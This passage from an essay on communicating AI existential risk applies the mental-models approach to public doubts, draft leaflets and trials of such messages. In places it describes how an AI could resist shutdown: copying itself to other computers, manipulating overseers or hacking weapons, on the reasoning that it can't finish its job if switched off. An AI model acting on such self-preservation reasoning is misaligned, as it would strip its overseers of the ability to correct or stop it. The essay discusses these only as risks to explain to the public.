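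People also have experience of companies and institutions. YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trust AI little or not at all, and a majority think companies are investing too much in it. Wynne lists tests that farmers applied to the scientists, such as whether their predictions came true, whether they admitted mistakes and whom they worked for. These tests are sensible for anyone who can't check the science.

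AI companies don't always do well on such tests. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. The University College London survey of AI researchers gives some support to people who suspect that the loudest voices aren't typical. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe a public debate that is dominated by a few powerful voices and tends to highlight extreme promises and threats.

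Distrust can't settle whether AI is dangerous, though. An executive who tries to attract investors by exaggerating what AI can do may exaggerate its dangers for the same reason, but companies also have a motive to play down the dangers of products they sell. Either motive is a reason to give the speaker's word less weight and look for evidence that doesn't depend on it.

The strongest scholarly support for doubters comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little to support them, including speculative calculations of when AI would pass a catastrophic tipping point. Few of the papers considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large companies. A considerable share described AI beyond human control in terms of mental states such as consciousness. So the respondent who dismissed the danger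 because AI can't be conscious was rejecting an argument that some scholars make, even though Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on consciousness.

The review is a limited guide to the danger itself, because Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024 and left out the reports and blog posts where much of the debate takes place. Weak support for a claim is a reason to be less confident in it, but it does not show that the claim is false.

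### Three sceptical arguments

Sceptics also make arguments that don't depend on special experience. Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and five other researchers set out three popular ones as premises and conclusions in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a journal article from March 2026. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. The paper therefore isn't a neutral assessment, but readers can check each step themselves.

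Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument on individual readers. The political version of the argument is that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and makes companies and politicians focus on future AI. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that the talk has these effects. They think ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and they note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They accept that there are some real trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data helps reduce discrimination but may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Even if the argument were entirely right, it would show only that people talk about extinction too much, and the chance of extinction could still be 5%.

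The argument from human frailty holds that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, selfishness and poor foresight. It concludes that we don't need to spend much on studying AI takeovers, because we already have good reasons to guard against these failings. Swoboda and colleagues object that several research groups could each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A defender could call that a failure of foresight too. But if every disaster counts as human frailty, the advice to reduce frailty is too vague to act on. To find out which failings matter most, somebody has to study how a takeover might happen, which is the research the argument was meant to make unnecessary. The argument does support the more modest conclusion that better management and regulation would reduce many serious risks.

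According to the checkpoints argument, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can decide not to build it, keep control of its electricity and chips, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons and, finally, switch it off. If people had an independent 20% chance of missing each checkpoint, they would miss all five about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). But if the same commercial pressure caused every miss, the chance of missing all five could be as high as 20%.

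Swoboda and colleagues reject the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence is built, because such a system could copy itself, hack into weapons or manipulate the people in charge. This reply works only against someone who accepts that AI could become that capable. The later checkpoints may still work for weaker systems.

They find the checkpoint before construction more promising. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". For this to work, people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it, but no leading AI company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed. A sceptic who relies on this checkpoint therefore has a reason to consider a law enforcing it.

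None of the three arguments shows that AI catastrophe can't happen. Each contains a point that a team should keep, and that point is more useful for deciding what to do than for estimating how likely the danger is.

### Sorting the doubts

A team can sort doubts by asking whether each one concerns a settled fact, a factual question that experts dispute, a value judgement, or local knowledge that the experts lack. The last two examples in the table are invented.

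| Kind of claim | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and settled | "It will only do as programed." | Correct it and give the evidence. |
| Factual and disputed | "I don't believe AI will pose an extinction level threat within the next century." | Say that experts disagree, and about what. |
| Value judgement | "We should help people who are suffering today before we worry about the future." | Don't correct it. Offer facts that bear on the choice. |
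| Local knowledge | "My hospital takes five years to change any computer system." | Check it and, if it holds up, change the diagram. |

Most remarks contain more than one claim, and the interviewer needs to separate the claims before judging them. For example, someone who says, "Climate change should come first, because AI is decades from being dangerous," is combining a value judgement with a disputed forecast. The interviewer can ask, "If you learned that the danger was much closer, would you still put climate change first?" If she says yes, she is mainly expressing a priority, and news about AI's progress won't change it. If she says no, her priority depends on the forecast, and she may want to know that experts disagree about it.

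The team will be tempted to call its own opinions settled. To guard against this, it can follow the same rule as with rival diagrams and treat a claim as settled only if a worried specialist and a sceptical one agree that it is. The belief that people can always switch AI off would then count as disputed.

Scheufele recommends explaining how scientists produce, test and revise their findings instead of stressing how certain any one finding is. This advice is useful for disputed claims. A leaflet could describe a test of whether an AI system resists shutdown and explain why a sceptic and a worried specialist draw different conclusions from the result.

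Local knowledge requires the most work from the experts. According to Nisbet, farmers in Cumbria came to trust scientists from a nearby research institute who were open about uncertainty. Farmers also helped the monitoring teams measure their sheep and discussed the results with them. In 1997 other scientists asked farmers about alternatives to the restrictions, such as giving sheep a compound that reduces how much caesium they absorb. The farmers and other groups rejected many of these alternatives, partly because using them would harm the lamb's image as an organic product. A team that hears about the slow hospital could ask staff at other hospitals whether theirs are slow too, and add to its model a delay between what AI can do and what hospitals use it for.

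Doubts about motives are often part knowledge and part error. "They only say it's dangerous to make it sound powerful" may be true of some executives, but it can't explain why researchers with nothing to sell also say AI is dangerous. The leaflet can list some of those researchers and their funders, and it should also include who paid for the leaflet itself.

### Sorting the fears

The same questions apply to people who are alarmed. In the Pew survey, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. Of these, 17% (about 10% of all adults) gave concern about controlling AI as their main reason, while 27% feared that AI would erode human abilities and connections.

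Someone who says scientists have proved that AI will kill everyone is making a factual error, since nobody has proved it and some experts put the chance near zero. One man told Pew that society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is a forecast that informed people disagree about. A person who says that even a 1% chance of extinction is too high has made a value judgement, though she might still want to know what a law to reduce that risk would cost.

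A teacher told Pew that children need to develop curiosity, problem-solving and critical thinking, and that AI was slowly taking these over. This may be local knowledge. If other teachers see the same thing, their observations would support the arrow from reliance on AI to weaker human skills in the gradual route to catastrophe. Teachers have often worried about new technology, so researchers should test pupils' skills before relying on teachers' impressions.

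Films influence some fears. Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a notable share of the answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But people can get true beliefs from films, and they can also dismiss a true belief because it sounds like a film, so the team should judge the claim itself, wherever it came from.

People who have worked in the technology industry are about as worried as the general public. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 43% of them were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of Americans overall. The question wasn't specifically about AI, and some of the industry workers may have had non-technical jobs, so this is weak evidence that the fear is well founded, but it does count against assuming that the fear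 comes from ignorance.

A team's coding can be biased in either direction. FrameWorks treated the fear of a takeover as a misconception, and a group of AI safety campaigners might let an alarming error pass because it helps their cause. A team can check for bias by reversing each claim and coding it again. If "AI will escape human control" is disputed, then "AI won't escape human control" must be disputed too. A team that codes the first as correct and the second as a misconception has taken a side, and should either defend its choice in print or change the codes.

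## Writing the message and testing whether it works

Once a team has sorted the doubts and fears it heard in interviews, it will have far more to explain than most people will read. A voter who reads a leaflet for one minute will get through about 250 words. The team therefore has to choose the few knowledge gaps and misconceptions that are both common and relevant to the decision.

### Choosing the gaps

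The confirmatory survey measures how common each gap is. The team can extend it to measure relevance by asking people whether they support a law to pause AI development, telling them one fact they had missed or got wrong, and then asking about the law again. The results in the table are invented.

| Gap or misconception | Share who have it | Share of those who then change their minds | Readers affected per 100 |
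|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know that specialists disagree about whether people could always switch AI off | 60% | 15% | 9 |
| Think an American law would bind developers abroad | 30% | 20% | 6 |
| Think AI can't hurt anyone without a robot body | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Don't know how engineers train an AI system | 90% | 1% | 0.9 |

Learning how AI is trained would change almost nobody's choice, though an AI engineer might want to start the leaflet there because hardly anyone understands it. The belief about robot bodies matters more to the people who hold it, but nine readers in ten would learn nothing from a paragraph on it. A web page could put that paragraph behind an optional link.

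Some people will change their answer just because they are asked twice. The team should therefore tell another group an irrelevant fact instead of the message, and subtract the share of that group who change their answer from the share who do so after reading the message.

### Turning a gap into a message

In *Behavioral Decision Research Intervention Reduces Risky Sexual Behavior* (2015), Downs, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues describe how they turned interviews with young women into an interactive video on sexual health. Most interviewees couldn't identify the moments when they could have chosen differently, so the video stops at such moments and the viewer decides what the character does next. Interviewees also tended to sort behaviour into "risky" and "safe", and many worried that condoms were pointless because they don't remove all the risk. The video therefore presents risk as a scale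 that goes up and down.

A voter who dismisses a pause because it wouldn't end all danger from AI is making a similar mistake. The leaflet could explain that a law can be worth passing even if it removes only part of the danger.

The message should also explain how a problem could arise. A reader who is told only that "experts say we might not be able to switch AI off" has to take their word for it. If she is told that the AI might copy itself to other computers, she can use that explanation to think about a new case, such as an AI system on a single computer with no internet connection.

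Where possible, the message should use words from the interviews. For example, people talk about switching AI off, while specialists write about "shutdown resistance". But everyday words can date quickly, so Downs and colleagues avoided slang, fashion and fast-changing technology when they updated their video in 2011.

Disputed points are the hardest to write about, because giving each side a paragraph can make experts look evenly split. The team can prevent this by stating exactly what the experts dispute, how many hold each view and which experts it counted. The count will lead some readers to side with the majority, but without it readers have to guess how much support each view has.

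### A specimen passage

This passage is for an American voter considering a hypothetical law to pause AI development.

> This law would stop American companies from developing more powerful AI until safety rules are in place. Supporters fear that such an AI could cause mass deaths and might copy itself to other computers before anyone could switch it off. Doubters answer that people control the chips and electricity it needs. In a small survey published in 2025, about one in three AI experts agreed that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. A pause could give researchers time to make AI safer. But it wouldn't bind other countries or stop people from misusing today's AI, and it could delay new medicines.

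| Words in the passage | Why the team chose them |
|---|---|
| "until safety rules are in place" | To judge the cost, a voter needs to know when the pause would end. |
| "mass deaths" | The size of the loss affects whether the law is worth its cost, and "catastrophe" is too vague. |
| "copy itself to other computers" | This explains how the off switch could fail, without the misleading word "escape". |
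| "control the chips and the electricity" | The sceptics get a mechanism too. |
| "about one in three AI experts" | In Severin Field's survey, 35% agreed. "Small" warns the reader that only 111 people replied. |
| "wouldn't bind other countries" | This limits how much of the danger the law could remove, and some voters don't know it. |
| "could delay new medicines" | This is a cost that readers can picture, though nobody knows how long the delay would be. |

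The passage gives no probability of catastrophe because experts' estimates differ so widely that they need explaining. If the survey showed that learning these estimates would change many people's minds, the team would have to include them.

The sentence about the survey could also mislead readers into thinking that the other two-thirds of experts disagreed, when some may have chosen the middle of the five-point scale. The team can't tell how people will interpret the sentence until it watches them read it.

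### Trying out the draft

Readers read the draft aloud, one at a time, and say whatever comes to mind. The tester explains nothing, because people who get the leaflet in the post will have nobody to explain it to them. One reader might stop at the second sentence and ask, "Why would it want to copy itself?" The team could then add the reason some specialists expect this, which is that an AI can't finish its job if somebody switches it off. New readers should try the revised version, since the first ones already know what it means.

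Five readers have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of exposing a problem that affects 30% of the audience, but only a 41% chance of exposing one that affects 10%. Several small rounds work better than one large one, because the team can fix the common problems before looking for rarer ones. Reading aloud can also reveal beliefs that the interviews missed. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a 2017 review, describes a British project on workplace chemicals in which researchers learned as much about how workers saw the risks from testing the message as from their earlier interviews.

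Experts check the facts, and for a leaflet on AI the team needs at least one specialist who fears catastrophe and one who doubts it. Each should mark false statements separately from those they would have worded differently, and say whether the passage presents their own side fairly. A supporter of the pause might complain that the specimen gives one benefit and three drawbacks. The team should then add a missing benefit only if it could change a voter's choice, since adding one just to even up the numbers would waste the reader's time. If the experts' corrections introduce technical terms, the team has to test the draft on ordinary readers again.

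A correct message may soon become outdated. Downs and colleagues had to edit their updated video almost as soon as they finished it, because a policy change made emergency contraception available without a prescription to patients under 17.

### Measuring success when nobody can act alone

The last test is a randomised trial. The team randomly assigns people to read its message, another message on the same subject or an unrelated text, so that the groups are alike on average at the start. If 50% of people understand a point without the message, the trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, and about 1,560 in each to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 55%.

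*New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* describes the final step of the mental-models approach as testing whether a message improves comprehension and helps people achieve the outcomes they prefer. With radon, researchers could check whether people fixed their houses, but nobody can test a message about AI catastrophe by waiting to see whether a vote prevented one.

The 2017 review suggests that attitudes may be a better measure than behaviour for society-wide technologies such as nuclear energy. A team that wants to inform people should record their attitudes but shouldn't count more worry or more support for the law as success.

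The team can measure understanding by asking readers about cases the passage doesn't mention. For example, it can ask, "A company in another country releases a more powerful AI during the pause. Has it broken this law?" It can also ask people to write the best case for the law and the best case against it, and have judges mark both without knowing which text each person read. If readers improve only at explaining one side, the message is probably closer to persuasion than the team intended.

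Decisions involve values as well as facts, as Dietz points out, so people's choices should also fit their own values. Before participants read the message, researchers could ask them whether they would accept slower medical progress in return for a lower risk of disaster. Suppose half would. The table gives invented figures for how much each half supports the pause after reading the message.

| | Read an unrelated text | Read the message |
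|---|---|---|
| Support among people who would accept slower progress | 55% | 70% |
| Support among people who wouldn't | 45% | 30% |
| Average support | 50% | 50% |
| Share whose choice fits their values | 55% | 70% |

Average support is the same in both groups, so a trial that measured only average attitudes would show no effect, even though the message has helped many people choose in line with what they care about. The team has to measure how well people's choices match their values together with how well they understand the facts, because a leaflet that greatly exaggerated the delay to medicines could also divide people by their values.

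### What 12 tests of the method found

The founders' 2002 manual said society should no more release an unproven message than an unproven drug. Few researchers who use the mental-models approach have followed this advice. The 2017 review, based on a February 2014 literature search, counted over 100 applications. Only 12 tested a message against a control or a baseline, and five of those reported randomly assigning people.

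| Subject of the randomised study | Compared with | Knowledge | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon (US) | Another brochure, or an unrelated task | Better | More favourable comments from readers |
| Mobile phone masts (Switzerland) | A text about an abbey, or a newspaper article | Better | Choices about where to put masts relied more on evidence |
| Transplants from animals to people (US) | Other formats of the same message | Better with some formats | No difference in how easy the formats were to follow |
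| Sexually transmitted disease (US) | A book with the same content, or brochures | No difference | Safer behaviour |
| Contraception (Germany) | Another brochure | No difference | No difference in attitudes or intentions |

All 12 studies reported some benefit, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Most measured several outcomes, so each had several chances to find an improvement. In the German study, for example, knowledge rose among readers of both brochures, but the mental-models brochure did no better than the other. Only four studies tested the message on its intended audience. Researchers may also have left failures unpublished, and the review covered only journal articles. Seven of the studies involved at least one founder of the method, though the review found no sign that these produced better results than the others.

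Researchers also tended to write the knowledge tests themselves, using the interviews that had shaped the message. This gives their message an advantage. On a test of 20 true/false questions, for example, the mental-models leaflet might cover all 20 and an equally well-written rival only 12. If readers learn half of the answers in their leaflet and guess on the remaining questions, getting half of their guesses right, those with the mental-models leaflet score 15 on average (10 learned + 5 guessed) and those with the rival score 13 (6 + 7).

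A defender could reply that the whole purpose of the interviews is to find those eight extra facts. That is a good reply if the facts matter to readers' decisions, but the people who wrote the leaflet shouldn't be the only ones to judge whether they do. People with no stake in either leaflet could write the questions, starting from the decision readers face. Or the rival leaflet could contain the same facts, as the book did in the American trial on sexually transmitted disease. The review considers that trial and the German one the best designed of the 12, and neither found that the mental-models message taught people more than its rivals did.

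The review also suggests asking people how well informed they feel. This avoids arguments over who writes the questions, but people can feel well informed after reading something false.

### A video that changed behaviour

*Interactive video behavioral intervention to reduce adolescent females' STD risk* (Downs, Murray and colleagues, 2004) reports the American trial of the original version of the sexual-health video. Researchers assigned 300 adolescent girls to the video, the book or commercially available brochures, with further sessions one, three and six months later. Girls in the video group were more likely to report abstaining in the first three months and reported fewer condom failures in the next three. They were also less likely to report being diagnosed with a sexually transmitted disease. According to the 2017 review, the video clearly reduced infections found by clinical tests,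 but Downs and colleagues describe that result as a non-significant trend.

A knowledge test alone would have missed these benefits. The video may have worked because it gave viewers practice. When the character chose a safer option, the video paused for 30 seconds so that viewers could rehearse what they would do themselves.

But we can learn little from this success about whether the interviews were worth doing. The book had the same content as the video, so the content can't explain why the video did better. The video's developers later suggested that the medium had made the difference. The interviews did show them what viewers needed to practise, but finding out how much that helped would require a trial comparing a video made with interviews to one made without them.

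Eichner, Salaway and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Seventeen Days in Ohio, Pennsylvania, and West Virginia*, tested the updated video in 20 clinics. They assigned 1,317 adolescents to watch either this video or one about safe driving. Six months later, 37% of those assigned the updated video and 38% of those assigned the driving video reported safe sexual behaviour over the previous three months. Pregnancies and infections didn't differ significantly either. This is disappointing, because a driving video should have been easy to outperform.

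The result may reflect problems with the trial more than problems with the video. Only 674 participants completed the six-month survey, although the developers had calculated that they needed 1,628, and programming errors destroyed some of the data. The published percentages give a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points worse to 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. In their conference poster *Evaluation of Video Intervention on Sex-Related Psychosocial and Behavioral Outcomes*, Murray, Ashcraft and Downs also call the study too small to detect differences in behaviour.

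*Video intervention to increase perceived self-efficacy for condom use* (Downs, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2018) does report one small benefit in the same trial. On a scale from 3 to 15, participants' confidence that they could obtain condoms rose by 0.75 points in the video group and 0.24 in the driving group. The change in their confidence about negotiating condom use with a partner did not differ between the groups.

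Only 61% of the participants assigned to the updated video finished its main part, even though the researchers paid them to do so. Voters aren't paid to read leaflets about AI, so a trial of such a leaflet should count everyone who receives it, including people who throw it away.

### Nuclear power in space

Of the 12 tests, the one on nuclear power in spacecraft is closest to AI catastrophe, because in both cases most citizens can do little except form an opinion and perhaps support a policy. *Public perceptions of the risks of an unfamiliar technology*, a Carnegie Mellon thesis, describes an experiment comparing a mental-models brochure with material from NASA. According to the 2017 review, the participants came from a nature society and answered 66 knowledge questions. Those who read the mental-models brochure knew more, but their attitudes to the technology were not significantly different.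 The study didn't report random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

The averages can't show whether some readers became more favourable and others less, as the voters did in the invented example.

Maharik and Fischhoff (1993), in *Risk Knowledge and Risk Attitudes Regarding Nuclear Energy Sources in Space*, also found that people who knew more usually viewed the technology more favourably, except in two groups from organisations with strong pro-industry or pro-environment positions. This is only a correlation, and people who like space technology may read more about it. But it suggests that information may change attitudes less once people have taken sides, so a trial on AI should report results separately for readers who already hold strong views.

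### Whether the research is worth its cost

In *Testing a new communication about food risk and benefit*, White, Boase and colleagues (2016) later followed all five steps of the method to write a text about the risks and benefits of eating mussels. They showed 658 young adults on lower incomes either this text or one of three BBC texts about mussels. Readers of the mental-models text knew more and had more positive attitudes. Among the 231 people who answered again a week later, those readers still knew more, but their attitudes and intentions no longer differed from the others'. The BBC texts were about carvings, cooking and a pollution incident, which made them a weak comparison for a test about how mussels affect human health.

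Like the earlier experiments, this one can't show whether a simpler method would have worked as well. For example, a team could skip the interviews, ask a good writer for a draft and improve it by having people read it aloud. The 2017 review acknowledges that a quicker approach might be nearly as effective, and notes that studies rarely report how the rival messages were developed.

Downs and colleagues argue that the research usually costs little compared with the programme it supports. Suppose interviews and surveys cost $150,000, and the leaflet goes to 2 million households. If they raise the share who understand the law from 40% to 45%, another 100,000 households understand it, at $1.50 each. But if reading drafts aloud would have raised the share to 44% for very little money, the interviews and surveys added only 20,000 households, at $7.50 each. A trial comparing the two leaflets would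 show which figure is more accurate.

### The Harvard book talk

Nobody appears to have run such a trial on AI catastrophe. FrameWorks tested how its texts affected people's views of AI in general, and Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages people found most motivating. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closer to the subject. It reports a survey at Harvard in March 2026, in which audience members answered the same questions before and after a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI. The paper is by Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, who moderated. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him for 35 and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

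People estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The paper uses the middle of each band and reports a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was for most people. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people stayed in the same band, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

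If people had just been answering carelessly, about as many would have moved down as up, so something about the evening probably raised their estimates. Without a control group, it is hard to know what. Soares's arguments may have convinced them, but people who have just spent an hour hearing about extinction may also feel some pressure to report more worry, even in an anonymous survey, as the paper acknowledges. No one asked them again later, and in the mussels experiment the effect on attitudes had gone within a week.

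The audience was also far from typical. About 180 people chose to attend a talk on a book with that title, and 93% of the matched group agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk didn't impress them, the results exaggerate its effect.

The talk seems to have affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups are too small to show how newcomers or experts in general would react.

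The survey asked no factual questions, so it can't show whether anyone understood the subject better. Average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people who had known little. The paper suggests they had gained clarity. But experts disagree widely about this probability, and a newcomer who learned that might reasonably have become less sure of her estimate.

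A future organiser could answer some of these questions cheaply by holding the talk twice. People would register as available for both dates, and the organiser would draw lots to decide who attended the first. A month after the first talk, and before the second, everyone would give an estimate and write down the best argument on each side. Those still waiting for the second talk would be the control group, though the results would apply only to people willing to register for such a talk.
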